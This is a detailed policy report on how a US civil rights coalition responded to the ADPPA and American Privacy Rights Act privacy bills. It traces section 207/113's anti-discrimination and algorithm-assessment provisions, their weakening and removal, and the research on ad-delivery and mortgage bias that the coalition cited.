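# The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and Federal Privacy Bills: The ADPPA and the American Privacy Rights Act

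## The coalition and what it asked of a privacy law before 2022

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a US coalition of more than 240 national organizations that lobbies Congress on civil rights. Since 2014 it has also pressed for rules on how companies use personal data, and it judges federal privacy bills largely by how they address discrimination. In 2022 it endorsed the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan House bill. In June 2024 it opposed a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) that no longer contained the civil rights provisions. Congress passed neither. In June 2026 the coalition criticized a House Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, on similar grounds.

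A. Philip Randolph, who led the Brotherhood of Sleeping Car Porters, founded the coalition in 1950 with Roy Wilkins of the NAACP and Arnold Aronson, a Jewish community leader, according to the Leadership Conference's *Strength in Coalition*. The coalition has coordinated national lobbying for every major civil rights law since 1957, according to its *About Us* page. Its sister organization, the Education Fund, handles research and public education. The two organizations launched the Center for Civil Rights and Technology in September 2023 (*Leadership Conference Education Fund Announces Its "Center for Civil Rights and Technology"*, 2023). The center works on AI and privacy, the accountability of technology companies, and broadband access.

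The coalition writes to committees in its own name, as in its *Letter for the Record* (2023) for a House privacy hearing. A task force on media and telecommunications joins it in some filings. Since 2023 the technology center has also signed letters, including the one on the SECURE Data Act. But many of the most detailed demands appear in joint letters with outside groups. Dozens of organizations had to agree on those texts, so a letter may omit a point only because the signers could not agree on it.

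### Why a civil rights coalition works on privacy

The coalition's work on data grew out of a forum that the Ford Foundation set up in 2011. According to the foundation's *Lessons from the Table*, four civil rights organizations met there with six groups that worked on media justice or technology, and the Education Fund hosted the monthly meetings in Washington. The groups first took up surprise phone bills and the price of calls from prison. Membership later passed 30, and the agenda grew to include facial recognition, predictive policing and commercial data. Ford judged the forum good at finding broad agreement but probably the wrong body to run a policy reform campaign.

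The coalition's slogan became "Privacy rights are civil rights." It summarizes an argument that companies collect personal data and use it in decisions about who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or a place at a school. Because of past segregation, a zip code or the name of a college in that data can stand in for race. Software that never receives an applicant's race can therefore reproduce the effects of segregation, and applicants can't see why they were turned down. The Leadership Conference's *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) describes a lending model, used by the company Upstart, that would have charged a hypothetical graduate of a historically Black college nearly $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a similar graduate of New York University.

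In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP to hand over its membership list, reasoning that people cannot associate freely without some privacy. The coalition and its allies quoted that ruling in *Support a Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law that Safeguards Civil Rights Online* (2022).

The coalition argued that a privacy bill should ban discrimination because existing laws, though they already prohibit it in many settings, have gaps. Its *NTIA Comments on Privacy, Equity, and Civil Rights*, filed in 2023 with a Commerce Department agency, drew on work by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a frequent partner. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers public accommodations such as hotels and restaurants but not retail stores, and how far it applies to online businesses is unsettled. On the Lawyers' Committee's reading, an online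 shop could charge women more, or refuse to sell to Christians, without breaking any federal civil rights statute. Title VII, which covers employment, may not apply to a service that uses a biased algorithm to choose which workers to recruit if the service does not count as an "employment agency."

Congress has legislated on privacy sector by sector (credit reports, health records) and has never passed a comprehensive statute on what companies may do with personal data. According to an undated count on the coalition's *Center for Civil Rights and Technology* page, 19 states have comprehensive privacy laws, and only two of those states explicitly prohibit discriminatory uses of data.

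### The legal terms and the path of a bill

Much of the argument over these bills concerns *disparate impact*, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended the harm. A disparity alone does not break the law. In an employment case, the worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, but the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

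In its 2023 comments, the Leadership Conference listed the Fair Housing Act, Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act among the statutes that cover disparate impact. Title II covers only intentional discrimination, which makes it hard to apply to software because software has no intent to prove. According to a Lawfare commentary, the drafters of the 1964 Act had human landlords and restaurant owners in mind, and privacy legislation could supply tools for dealing with decisions that machines make. President Trump has since issued an executive order directing federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability, as Banks et al. (2026) note in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*. The order leaves the statutes in force but makes private lawsuits more important.

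A *private right of action* lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law, without waiting for a regulator to act. Business groups usually resist it because they expect class actions over minor violations. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. States may enact stricter rules if Congress sets a *floor*, but not if it sets a *ceiling*.

Sponsors of a large House bill often begin by circulating a discussion draft, an unnumbered text meant to collect objections. Once a member introduces it, a consumer privacy bill goes to the Energy and Commerce Committee. At a *markup*, members amend the text and vote on whether to send it forward, typically in a subcommittee first and then in the full committee. The majority's leaders then decide whether to schedule a vote of the whole House. A bill that passes the House must also pass the Senate and get the president's signature (or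 enough votes to override a veto). If a bill has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, it dies, and its sponsors must start again.

### Two of the 2019 examples, and what researchers found later

The coalition's allies have compiled a long record of harms. Brody (2024), testifying for the Lawyers' Committee, attached a 43-page appendix with 255 footnotes. Enough research now exists to test two items that the coalition and 25 other groups cited in a joint letter of April 19, 2019.

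The first concerned job ads on Facebook. The signers cited a WIRED report on new academic work, evidently *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019). The researchers spent more than $8,500 on ads and gave Facebook identical targeting instructions for different jobs. Facebook chose who saw each ad through an auction that took into account the advertiser's bid and Facebook's own estimate of how relevant each user would find the ad. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 percent female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black.

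To test whether viewers' clicks were producing the skew, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images more than 98 percent transparent, so that people saw a blank square while the image data remained. Delivery still differed with the hidden picture, which suggests that Facebook was classifying the images automatically. The researchers cautioned that they had measured their own ads and could not draw conclusions about job ads in general.

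Meta, Facebook's parent, agreed in a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department to reduce such skew in housing ads, and it later extended the fix to employment and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the result. The settlement measures skew as

V = ½ Σ |E − D|,

where E is a group's share of all ad views among the users eligible to see the ad, D is its share of the views the ad actually received, and the sum runs over the groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible views but the ad's own views split 40 to 60, V is 0.1. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, Meta must keep V below 0.1 by gender for 91.7 percent of ads, and by estimated race for 81 percent.

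Imana and colleagues ran the same ads with and without Meta's system and found that it reduced the skew. It also raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. An alternative they devised reached more people in every group for less money, so the extra cost came from Meta's design. The skew that worried the signers in 2019 was real and a company could reduce it, but a badly chosen measure lets the company comply while fewer people see an apartment ad.

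Measuring a racial gap requires some data on race, which complicates any privacy bill. Meta does not know its users' race, so it infers race from surnames and zip codes to measure such gaps. The coalition has never asked for a ban on collecting such data. In its 2023 letter, the Leadership Conference called demographic data essential for documenting inequality.

The April 2019 signers' second example was a Berkeley mortgage study, which estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid $250 million to $500 million a year in extra interest. Mortgage Professional America's *Black, Latino borrowers pay higher interest, study finds* reported that Adair Morse, one of the researchers, blamed "algorithmic strategic pricing," in which software works out which applicants are less likely to shop around. The published version, *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues,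 2022), put the cost at over $450 million a year. It compared borrowers of equal risk whose loans had government-backed insurance or guarantees, so default risk is a poor explanation for the gap. The gap was no larger at online lenders than at traditional ones, and it was smaller on some types of loan.

Other economists dispute the size of that gap. Borrowers can pay "discount points" up front in return for a lower rate, so comparing rates alone can mislead. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2020) used data on rates, points and fees together, and found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates and that lenders offered everyone the same schedule of rates and points. The Boston Fed's *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, which used a different method and loans from 2018 and 2019, reports a small remaining gap. It found that Black borrowers would accept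 a rate at least 2.0 basis points (0.02 percentage points) higher, and Hispanic borrowers at least 1.5, to get the choices that lenders offered comparable white borrowers. On a $300,000 loan, 2 basis points come to about $60 a year. Some unequal pricing probably exists, but the figure in the April letter seems to be a poor estimate of its size.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that race-blind automated systems approve minority mortgage applicants less often, and that these applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher debt relative to the value of the home. Observed risk factors explain most of the gap in lenders' denials, and risk factors missing from the data explain at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points. These findings are good evidence against widespread biased treatment by lenders, but they also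 describe a neutral rule with unequal results, which disparate-impact law examines. Whether the rule is legal would depend on whether another rule could predict default as well with a smaller gap.

### From principles to provisions

The coalition published its first text on the subject in February 2014, during a 90-day White House review of big data. It released the Civil Rights Principles for the Era of Big Data with more than a dozen other groups. In *Civil and Human Rights Orgs Speak Out for the First Time* (2014), the coalition said this was the first time national civil rights organizations had spoken publicly on the issue. The five principles were to stop high-tech profiling, ensure fairness in automated decisions, preserve constitutional protections, give individuals more control over their information, and protect people from inaccurate data. They addressed police and government databases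 as much as lenders. They included no private right of action and did not address preemption.

Open MIC's *Civil Rights Leaders Announce Principles to Protect Civil Rights and Technology* (2020) reproduces in full an October 2020 update that went further. The 26 signers wanted automated systems judged primarily by their impacts, and said that for many high-stakes decisions it was best to use no automated tool at all. The update dropped the separate heading for accuracy and added two new ones, one on transparency and accountability and one on making technology serve people who have faced discrimination.

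By then the coalition had begun to address Congress directly. In February 2019 it joined more than 40 groups in signing *Address Data-driven Discrimination, Protect Civil Rights*, a letter to the leaders of four House and Senate committees. The signers restated the 2014 principles and added that both agencies and individuals should be able to enforce the law. They argued that marginalized communities historically could not rely on the government to protect their rights, which is why most civil rights laws let people sue. They urged Congress to reject any privacy bill that did not reflect these values.

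The April 2019 letter listed ten provisions based on the values. On May 25, 2022, shortly before the ADPPA appeared, the coalition and its allies sent congressional leaders a shorter list with 57 signers. The table matches the ten provisions to their nearest counterparts in the 2022 list.

| April 2019 | May 2022 |
|---|---|
| 1. Ban on using personal data to discriminate in employment, housing, credit, education or insurance, directly or by disparate impact | Ban on using personal data to discriminate by protected characteristics |
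| 2. The same ban for public accommodations, including online businesses | No separate request; public accommodations are a priority area for bias testing |
| 3. Ban on using personal data for deceptive voter suppression | None |
| 4. Compulsory company audits for bias and privacy risks | Testing of automated decision systems for bias and other risks |
| 5. Plain notices for consumers, full annual reports for researchers and regulators | Transparency that helps consumers and supports oversight |
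| 6. Freedom for researchers to test platforms for discrimination | Transparency that supports research |
| 7. A federal agency with rulemaking and enforcement powers and enough resources | Enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| 8. Rights to access, correct and delete personal data and inferences from it | The same rights, without mention of inferences |
| 9. Private right of action | Private right of action |
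| 10. A national baseline that states may exceed, with no preemption of state civil rights laws | Preservation of state civil rights laws and other important protective state laws |

The 2022 list also included two requests with no close match in 2019. The signers wanted companies to minimize the data they collect, with clear rules on permitted uses, and they wanted Congress to regulate data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information. The other requests were less demanding, or at least less precise, and the signers acknowledged that there were "many avenues" to a good law.

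The term "disparate impact," used in the 2019 wording, no longer appeared. The signers may have expected bias testing to address unintended disparities, since it can reveal them. But a court could read a ban on discriminating by protected characteristics as covering only deliberate discrimination, so a company that found a disparity would not necessarily have violated the ban. The 2019 wording would have ruled out that reading.

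## Support for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act in 2022

Shortly after the coalition's May letter, three senior members of Congress released a discussion draft of the ADPPA: Frank Pallone, the Democratic chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the committee's senior Republican; and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Pallone, McMorris Rodgers and two House colleagues introduced the bill on June 21, 2022, and the committee approved a rewritten text on July 20. The civil rights provisions were in section 207. Its wording changed at each stage, so the coalition's praise for one version may not apply to another.

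### How section 207 worked

*American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the bill, contains the approved text. Section 207(a) applied to most companies and nonprofits that handle personal data, and to the contractors that process data for them. It barred them from using the data to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, or in a way that "otherwise makes unavailable" equal access to goods and services on any of those grounds. This rule would have prohibited an online shop from charging women more, which was the Lawyers' Committee's example of a gap in federal law. The law firm Mintz, writing on JD Supra about the similar ban in the discussion draft, noted that it did not depend on existing civil rights statutes and so might create a new federal prohibition.

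The bill's exceptions let companies use personal data to test themselves for unlawful discrimination, including the data on race that such tests need. Companies could also use personal data to diversify a pool of applicants, participants or customers. Private clubs were exempt.

Section 207(c) covered algorithms, which the bill defined as machine learning or similarly complex computation that makes decisions using personal data or helps people make them. The definition included ranking and recommending content. The section placed the heavier duty on "large data holders," companies with annual revenue of at least $250 million that, in the past year, had handled data on more than 5 million people or devices and sensitive data on more than 200,000. It required these companies to submit an impact assessment to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) every year if they used an algorithm in a way that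 posed a "consequential risk of harm."

The assessment had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, data and outputs, and judge whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. It also had to describe what the company had done, or would do, to reduce potential harms. The listed harms included harm to minors; unequal access to housing, jobs, credit, health care and public accommodations; and disparate impact by any of the six protected characteristics or by political party registration, which the ban did not cover.

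The bill separately required anyone it covered, whatever their size, to evaluate any algorithm they knowingly developed for "consequential" decisions. Before deployment, they had to review its design, structure and inputs, including the training data, to reduce the same risks. Companies had to send each assessment or evaluation to the FTC within 30 days of finishing it. Publishing a summary was optional.

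| Duty | Who owed it | Starting when | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminatory use of personal data | All covered companies, nonprofits and their contractors | 180 days after enactment | The FTC and states at once; individuals two years later |
| Annual impact assessment | Large data holders with risky algorithms | Within two years of enactment | The FTC and states |
| Evaluation before deployment | Developers of algorithms for consequential decisions | Within two years of enactment | The FTC and states |

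The bill would have let the FTC seek civil penalties for a first violation, a power it generally lacks. It would also have required the FTC to pass evidence of discrimination to the federal agencies that could act on it. State attorneys general and state privacy agencies could have sued in federal court for damages and penalties.

The bill let individuals sue over the ban starting about two and a half years after enactment, but not over a missing or careless assessment. A court could award them compensatory damages, attorney's fees and an order to stop the practice. The bill set no fixed minimum sum per violation. Plaintiffs had to notify the FTC and their state attorney general, who had 60 days to decide whether to join the case. The bill shielded a company from private suits if it had less than $25 million in revenue, handled data on fewer than 50,000 people and earned less than half its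 revenue from transferring data.

### The letters of June and July

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2022) wrote to the committee's leaders on June 14, the day of the subcommittee's hearing on the discussion draft. The coalition was "encouraged" by the draft and called its civil rights protections strong. It predicted that the bill would stop algorithms from reproducing discrimination in recruiting, mortgage lending, health care, ridesharing and other services. It also warned against loopholes that would let companies avoid compliance.

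The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2022), written for the July 20 markup, repeated much of the coalition's wording from June. The coalition now called the ADPPA "the best opportunity" for a strong law. It no longer listed sexual orientation among the grounds on which companies would have to address disparate impact. It also asked for an independent auditor, whereas in June it had told the committee that the draft required independent audits.

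Both changes follow revisions to the bill. *House and Senate Leaders Confer Regarding Bipartisan Discussion Draft*, a summary by the law firm Stradley Ronon, confirms that the draft listed sexual orientation. *Congress Releases Draft Privacy Bill* (2022), by the law firm Orrick, describes the auditor clause. The introduced text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 8152* (2022).

| | Discussion draft, early June | Introduced, June 21 | Approved, July 20 |
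|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation among the grounds for disparate impact | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Outside auditor or researcher | "Whenever possible" | "To the extent possible" | No requirement |
| Algorithms to evaluate before deployment | Those that handle personal data | Those that handle personal or publicly available data | Those that handle personal data for consequential decisions |

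Within a week of the first letter, the sponsors removed sexual orientation from the bill's discrimination ban by replacing "gender, sexual orientation" with "sex." The legal effect was probably small. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. The committee described its ban as in line with current Supreme Court precedent and cited *Bostock* in its report. But *Bostock* interpreted an employment statute, and a later court could have declined to extend it to a privacy law, a risk that express wording would have removed. The coalition did not mention the deletion in July, and it still wrote "gender" where the bill now had "sex."

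Removing the auditor clause did more damage, although the June letter had overstated what the draft required. The clause required companies to hire an outside auditor only "whenever possible," and a company could often find a reason why it wasn't. Still, the clause created a presumption in favor of outside review, and without it a company could review its own work.

The approved text also narrowed the assessments in ways that the coalition did not raise in July. According to Stradley Ronon, the discussion draft treated a company with enough revenue as a large data holder if it had data on 5 million people or sensitive data on 100,000. The approved text required both and raised the second threshold to 200,000. Orrick described the draft as covering any algorithm that a large data holder used on personal data, whereas the approved text covered only those posing a consequential risk. Some of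 these limits were sensible, since few people would benefit from annual reports on low-risk algorithms such as spam filters. But the coalition's statement to the committee that the protections "remain strong" was a fairer description of the ban than of the assessments.

Its list of sectors also overstated the bill's coverage. The bill excluded data that an employer collects from job applicants and uses only for hiring, so a biased résumé screener could have escaped both the ban and the assessments. The bill would have applied more easily to Facebook's delivery of job ads, which uses data on people who have not yet applied. It mostly covered businesses under the FTC's authority, which excludes banks, so the ban would have applied to a mortgage company but not to a bank using the same software.

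### Did the bill go beyond California's law?

In its July letter, the coalition wrote that the ADPPA "raises the bar for civil rights" and argued that it went further than existing state privacy laws, including California's. It cited the bill's ban on discriminatory uses of data and its requirement that companies assess their technology and reduce its harms. California's law was the natural comparison because the ADPPA would have preempted much of it.

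As a claim about discrimination, this was probably right. The committee named five states that had passed privacy laws by then: California, Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed overriding state law, so it had good reason to look for a counterexample. On July 18, the ACLU (2022) listed state protections stronger than the bill's, but none was a comparable ban or a duty to assess algorithms for bias. The coalition later found that only two of 19 state privacy laws explicitly prohibited discriminatory uses of data, which also supports the claim.

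However, the comparison leaves out state civil rights codes, which may forbid the same conduct without mentioning data. The ADPPA would have preserved those codes and whatever protection they gave residents. California had also created a privacy agency with power to write rules on privacy and cybersecurity audits, so the state's protections could grow without a new statute.

On privacy more broadly, some states had stronger protections than the ADPPA. The ACLU pointed out that Virginia and Colorado required companies to get a person's consent before processing sensitive data at all, and that California's constitutional right to privacy applies against private companies. The ACLU had also objected that California treated data on race, religion and union membership as sensitive while the ADPPA did not, but the version approved at markup covered all three. The coalition's claim therefore holds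 for the civil rights section but not for the bill as a whole.

### Objections to the ban and its enforcement

Large companies wanted a national privacy law. In June the coalition cited a call for one from 51 firms, including IBM and Amazon. On the business side, the main dispute was over who could sue and whether states could add their own rules. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put the cost of 50 separate state laws at more than $1 trillion over ten years. In *A Review the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the foundation's Daniel Castro welcomed the bipartisan draft but judged that it had failed to settle either question. After the subcommittee's markup on June 23, WilmerHale's *ADPPA Formally Introduced in the House and Modified* (2022) also identified both as likely sticking points.

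The bill's sponsors tried to address fears of opportunistic lawsuits. A plaintiff seeking an order to stop a practice would have had to give the company 45 days to fix it first. A lawyer's demand for payment would have had to include a link to an FTC page explaining people's rights, and the bill prohibited sending one before the 60-day notice period ended. The bill also required the FTC to study the economic effects of these demands. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) reported that some commentators saw novel compromises in the bill's provisions on private lawsuits and preemption.

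The ACLU called many of these compromises "an obstacle course." It pointed out that privacy harms are hard to price, so a law without fixed damages gives most victims little reason to sue, and lawyers little reason to take the case when fees are at the judge's discretion. Companies could also send most adults' claims to private arbitration. These criticisms apply to the approved text and weaken the coalition's assurance that individuals could enforce the bill. But the committee's version addressed some of the ACLU's other complaints. It shortened the four-year wait before private suits to two years from the date the law took effect. The ACLU had also objected that a plaintiff could lose all rights by omitting the required wording from a demand letter. Under the approved text, the court could dismiss the suit, but the plaintiff could correct the error and revive it.

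The ACLU had more praise for section 207. It noted that the ban reached online services and covered sex, which federal law on public accommodations omits. But it wanted the ban to include the words "disparate impact." The ACLU thought the phrase "otherwise makes unavailable" already covered disparate impact, because the Supreme Court had interpreted similar words in the Fair Housing Act that way in 2015. That decision was 5–4, though, and the ACLU did not want to rely on the Court to agree again.

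Its worry was justified, because Congress would have used "disparate impact" in the assessment duty but not in the ban a page earlier, and a company's lawyers could have argued that the difference was deliberate. On that reading, a lender could report a large racial gap to the FTC without breaking any rule, as long as it had not intended the gap. The coalition's May list had the same weakness.

The ACLU also asked the committee to cover banks and job applicants, require full assessments from more companies, apply the civil rights section to publicly available data, and require public summaries. The approved bill did none of these. The ACLU still described the bill as calling for an independent auditor "when possible," so it had probably worked from an earlier text.

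The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights* called the deleted auditor requirement "vital." In comments at an FTC forum, published as *Automated Systems and Discrimination*, the same newsletter objected that anyone at a company could do the assessment, without consulting the people the algorithm might harm or measuring its actual effects. Section 207 required a company to describe its steps to reduce harm but left it to decide whether to calculate any disparity, and it set no numerical limit like the one in Meta's settlement over housing ads.

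The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law endorsed the bill and urged Congress to keep strengthening it. It called a robust private right of action essential, citing the same distrust of government enforcement that the coalition had voiced in 2019, and judged the bill's enforcement "reasonable." The ACLU withheld a recommendation on the committee vote and left its position on a floor vote open. The two groups wanted much the same law but differed on how valuable a national ban would be if ordinary people found it hard to enforce.

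### The committee vote and the letter of March 2023

The Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill on July 20 by 53 votes to 2. No comprehensive consumer privacy bill had advanced that far in the House. The coalition and its allies wrote to Speaker Nancy Pelosi in August, but California officials objected that the bill would override their state's law, and the House never voted on it. The committee filed its formal report on December 30, days before the Congress ended, and LegiScan's *US HB8152* (2022) records the bill as having "died in chamber."

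The new House held a privacy hearing on March 1, 2023. In its letter for the record, the Leadership Conference stated that it had "endorsed" the ADPPA, a word it had not used in either of its 2022 letters to the committee. It gave the civil rights provisions, the limits on data collection and the three levels of enforcement as key reasons. It then listed what any successor "must include":

- a ban on discriminatory uses of personal data in providing goods or services;
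- preservation of state civil rights laws and other important state protections;
- limits on the data that companies collect;
- a private right of action;
- enforcement by both federal and state authorities.

Earlier in the letter, the coalition had praised the ADPPA's requirements to test algorithms for bias, and it may have thought that a ban would be hard to enforce without them. But its list of demands did not include algorithmic impact assessments or the independent auditor it had previously requested, so a sponsor could have left out both and still met every demand.

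## The removal of civil rights provisions from the American Privacy Rights Act in June 2024

On April 7, 2024, McMorris Rodgers, by then chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a joint draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Much of its text came from the ADPPA, including the ban on discriminatory uses of data and the duty to assess algorithms.

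The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter for the Record* (2024) dates from April 17, the day of a House subcommittee hearing on the draft. The center was still reviewing the text but welcomed it, for much the same reasons the coalition had endorsed the ADPPA. It also asked Congress to stop data brokers from inappropriately selling personal data to governments and companies, to close loopholes, and to reconsider which organizations and protected classes the bill covered, though it did not name the classes it thought were missing. It also raised a concern about state privacy laws and asked that the protections already in the draft remain.

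The committee released a revised draft in May. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024), the revision would have let people ask all registered data brokers at once to delete their data, which partly met the coalition's request. The subcommittee approved the draft by voice vote on May 23.

### What the drafts contained

The April 9 House print, *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), put civil rights and algorithms in section 13 and a new right to opt out of automated decisions in section 14. The May revision divided the bill into two titles, and the coalition later cited the civil rights section as section 113.

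The ban used almost the same words as the ADPPA's and listed the same six characteristics. It still did not mention disparate impact, so it kept the ambiguity that had worried the ACLU in 2022. A new exception let companies advertise economic opportunities to underrepresented groups. The duties to assess algorithms every year and to evaluate them before deployment also carried over, but their reach changed in several ways:

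- The definition of an algorithm now included ordinary statistics, so a simple scoring formula would count.
- A company with enough revenue could qualify as a large data holder through either its ordinary data or its sensitive data. The ADPPA had required both.
- Small businesses escaped the whole bill, including the ban. The ADPPA had excused them only from some duties.

In its April letter, the center described these duties as requirements to test algorithms for bias and measure their potential impacts. This overstated them, since the April text, like the ADPPA, did not require a company to calculate a disparity or hire an outside reviewer. The May revision may have required outside review. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, described the earlier APRA text as requiring large data holders to obtain assessments from independent third parties. If that is right, the sponsors restored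 a safeguard that the ADPPA had lost in 2022, then deleted it a month later.

The opt-out had no counterpart in the ADPPA. A company that used an algorithm to make or help make a "consequential decision" would have had to notify each person affected, explain how the algorithm worked and its possible outcomes, and let the person opt out. Consequential decisions included those about housing, jobs, education, health care, insurance, credit and access to public accommodations. The section did not specify how a company should make the decision for anyone who opted out, and it did not require a human reviewer. The May revision added an exception for companies that would find an opt-out prohibitively costly or technically impracticable.

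On June 20 the committee released a third draft of the American Privacy Rights Act, which omitted both sections and used section 113 for compliance guidelines instead. By The Record's count, the deleted material had filled 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages. The new draft kept most of the privacy framework, including the limits on data collection, the rules for data brokers and the right to sue.

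The June draft also excluded "on-device data" from the bill. The civil rights section had applied only to data the bill covered, so restoring it word for word would have provided less protection than before. A company could have run a discriminatory algorithm on a customer's phone without violating the ban, as long as the data stayed on the phone.

### A lender under each draft

Suppose a nonbank online lender has annual revenue of $400 million and holds financial records on 300,000 people. It builds software that scores applicants partly by the college they attended. The software turns down graduates of historically Black colleges more often than other applicants with similar incomes and debts, although nobody at the company intended this. The lender would probably have been a large data holder under the April draft, which treated financial information as sensitive.

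| | April draft | June draft | Federal law in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory scoring | Banned, but perhaps only if deliberate | No ban | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans it, and regulators then applied the act to unintended disparities |
| Review of the software | Evaluation before use and a yearly assessment, both sent to the FTC | None | No similar duty to report to the FTC |
| Applicant's options | Notice and a right to opt out | None | A right to learn the reasons for a refusal |

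Deleting the ban would have changed little for this lender, since existing credit law was at least as strict. Deleting the assessments and the opt-out would have mattered more. An applicant can learn from a refusal letter why the lender turned them down, but not whether the software treats a whole group worse.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, already regulates how the lender in this example handles customers' information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the April draft treated companies subject to that act as complying with the APRA's "related provisions." The lender would have struggled to use this clause to avoid the civil rights section, because a financial privacy law has little to do with discrimination. But the May revision exempted such companies from the entire APRA for data that the older law covers, so the lender might have owed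 its applicants nothing under section 113 even before the sponsors deleted it.

The Lawyers' Committee's example of an online shop that charges women more shows the effect of the removal more clearly. The April draft would have banned the practice unless the shop was a small business, while the June draft left in place the gap in federal law that allows it.

### The coalition's response

On June 21, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' media and telecommunications task force called the deletion "completely unacceptable" in *Civil Rights Advocates Decry Removal of Civil Rights Protections in APRA* and urged lawmakers to reverse it. The task force argued that people who unfairly lose an opportunity get little comfort from learning that it happened in private. It did not yet ask members of Congress to vote against the bill.

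The Lawyers' Committee criticized the removal of civil rights protections on June 24, in *Current draft bill strips out civil rights protections and weakens privacy*. It also attacked the exclusion of on-device data, warning that the loophole would grow as phones became powerful enough to run more AI themselves. It noted that McMorris Rodgers's earlier privacy bill, the Control Our Data Act, had contained anti-discrimination provisions.

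On June 25 the Leadership Conference, the Lawyers' Committee and the ACLU led a letter that 56 groups signed. The *Civil Society Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee Leadership* (2024) asked the committee to postpone the markup scheduled for June 27 and to restore section 113. Otherwise, the groups wrote, "the bill should not advance." They also complained that the sponsors had cut the provisions without consulting them or studying the effect.

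The deletion united the ACLU, which had not endorsed the ADPPA, with two groups that had. Another signer, the Center for Democracy & Technology, had been enthusiastic about the April draft. Its privacy co-director, Eric Null, told The Record that the cuts would make it "nearly impossible" for civil society groups to support the bill.

The signers described a broader problem than their requested remedy would address. They mentioned discrimination based on sexual orientation, gender identity and immigration status, none of which section 113 had listed. They did not ask the committee to drop the on-device exclusion. Some signers had further objections, including the National Consumer Law Center (2024), which called the new draft "worse than no bill," partly because it exempted credit bureaus and debt collectors. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also opposed the loss of the Federal Communications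 Commission's authority over telecommunications privacy.

McMorris Rodgers introduced the new text as H.R. 8818 on the day of the letter. The U.S. House of Representatives lists Pallone, Gus Bilirakis and Jan Schakowsky as cosponsors. Two days later, committee staff announced that the markup had been canceled, when members and the public were already arriving.

That day the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights issued a statement, *House Energy and Commerce Leadership Heed Calls from Civil Rights Leaders*, from Koustubh "K.J." Bagchi, who headed its technology center. Bagchi said the coalition was happy that McMorris Rodgers and Pallone had "decided to pull" the bill. He asked them to restore the protections and to cover sexual orientation and gender identity, which he said earlier APRA drafts had omitted. The coalition had said nothing when the ADPPA's sponsors deleted sexual orientation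 in 2022, and in April 2024 it had asked only in general terms for a better list of protected classes. Restoring section 113 alone would no longer be enough to win its wholehearted support.

### Why the sponsors cut the provisions

The offices of McMorris Rodgers and Pallone did not respond to The Record's request for comment. Joe Jones, research director at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), told the outlet that "horse trading" was the likely explanation for the cut. He observed that Pallone seemed to support the new draft after not clearly backing the earlier ones. He also gave a practical reason for the cut, saying that adding too much to a privacy bill can delay it and that lawmakers could regulate AI in separate legislation.

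Republicans and business groups had reasons to want the section removed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had objected to the draft's algorithm provisions in the spring. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had called the earlier version "woke," according to *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill* (MacCleery, 2024). The sponsors most likely gave up the section to win Republican votes. McMorris Rodgers's earlier bill suggests that she had no objection in principle to a ban on discrimination.

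The Software & Information Industry Association welcomed the deletion. Its president, Chris Mohr, began his list of "positive changes" with the removal of the civil rights, algorithm and opt-out provisions. He did not explain what was wrong with them, and he still objected to the bill's definition of sensitive data, its limits on advertising and its rules on children. Duball reported in *Stakeholders consider impacts of latest APRA draft text* that two advertising associations complained the same draft "would eviscerate the modern advertising industry."

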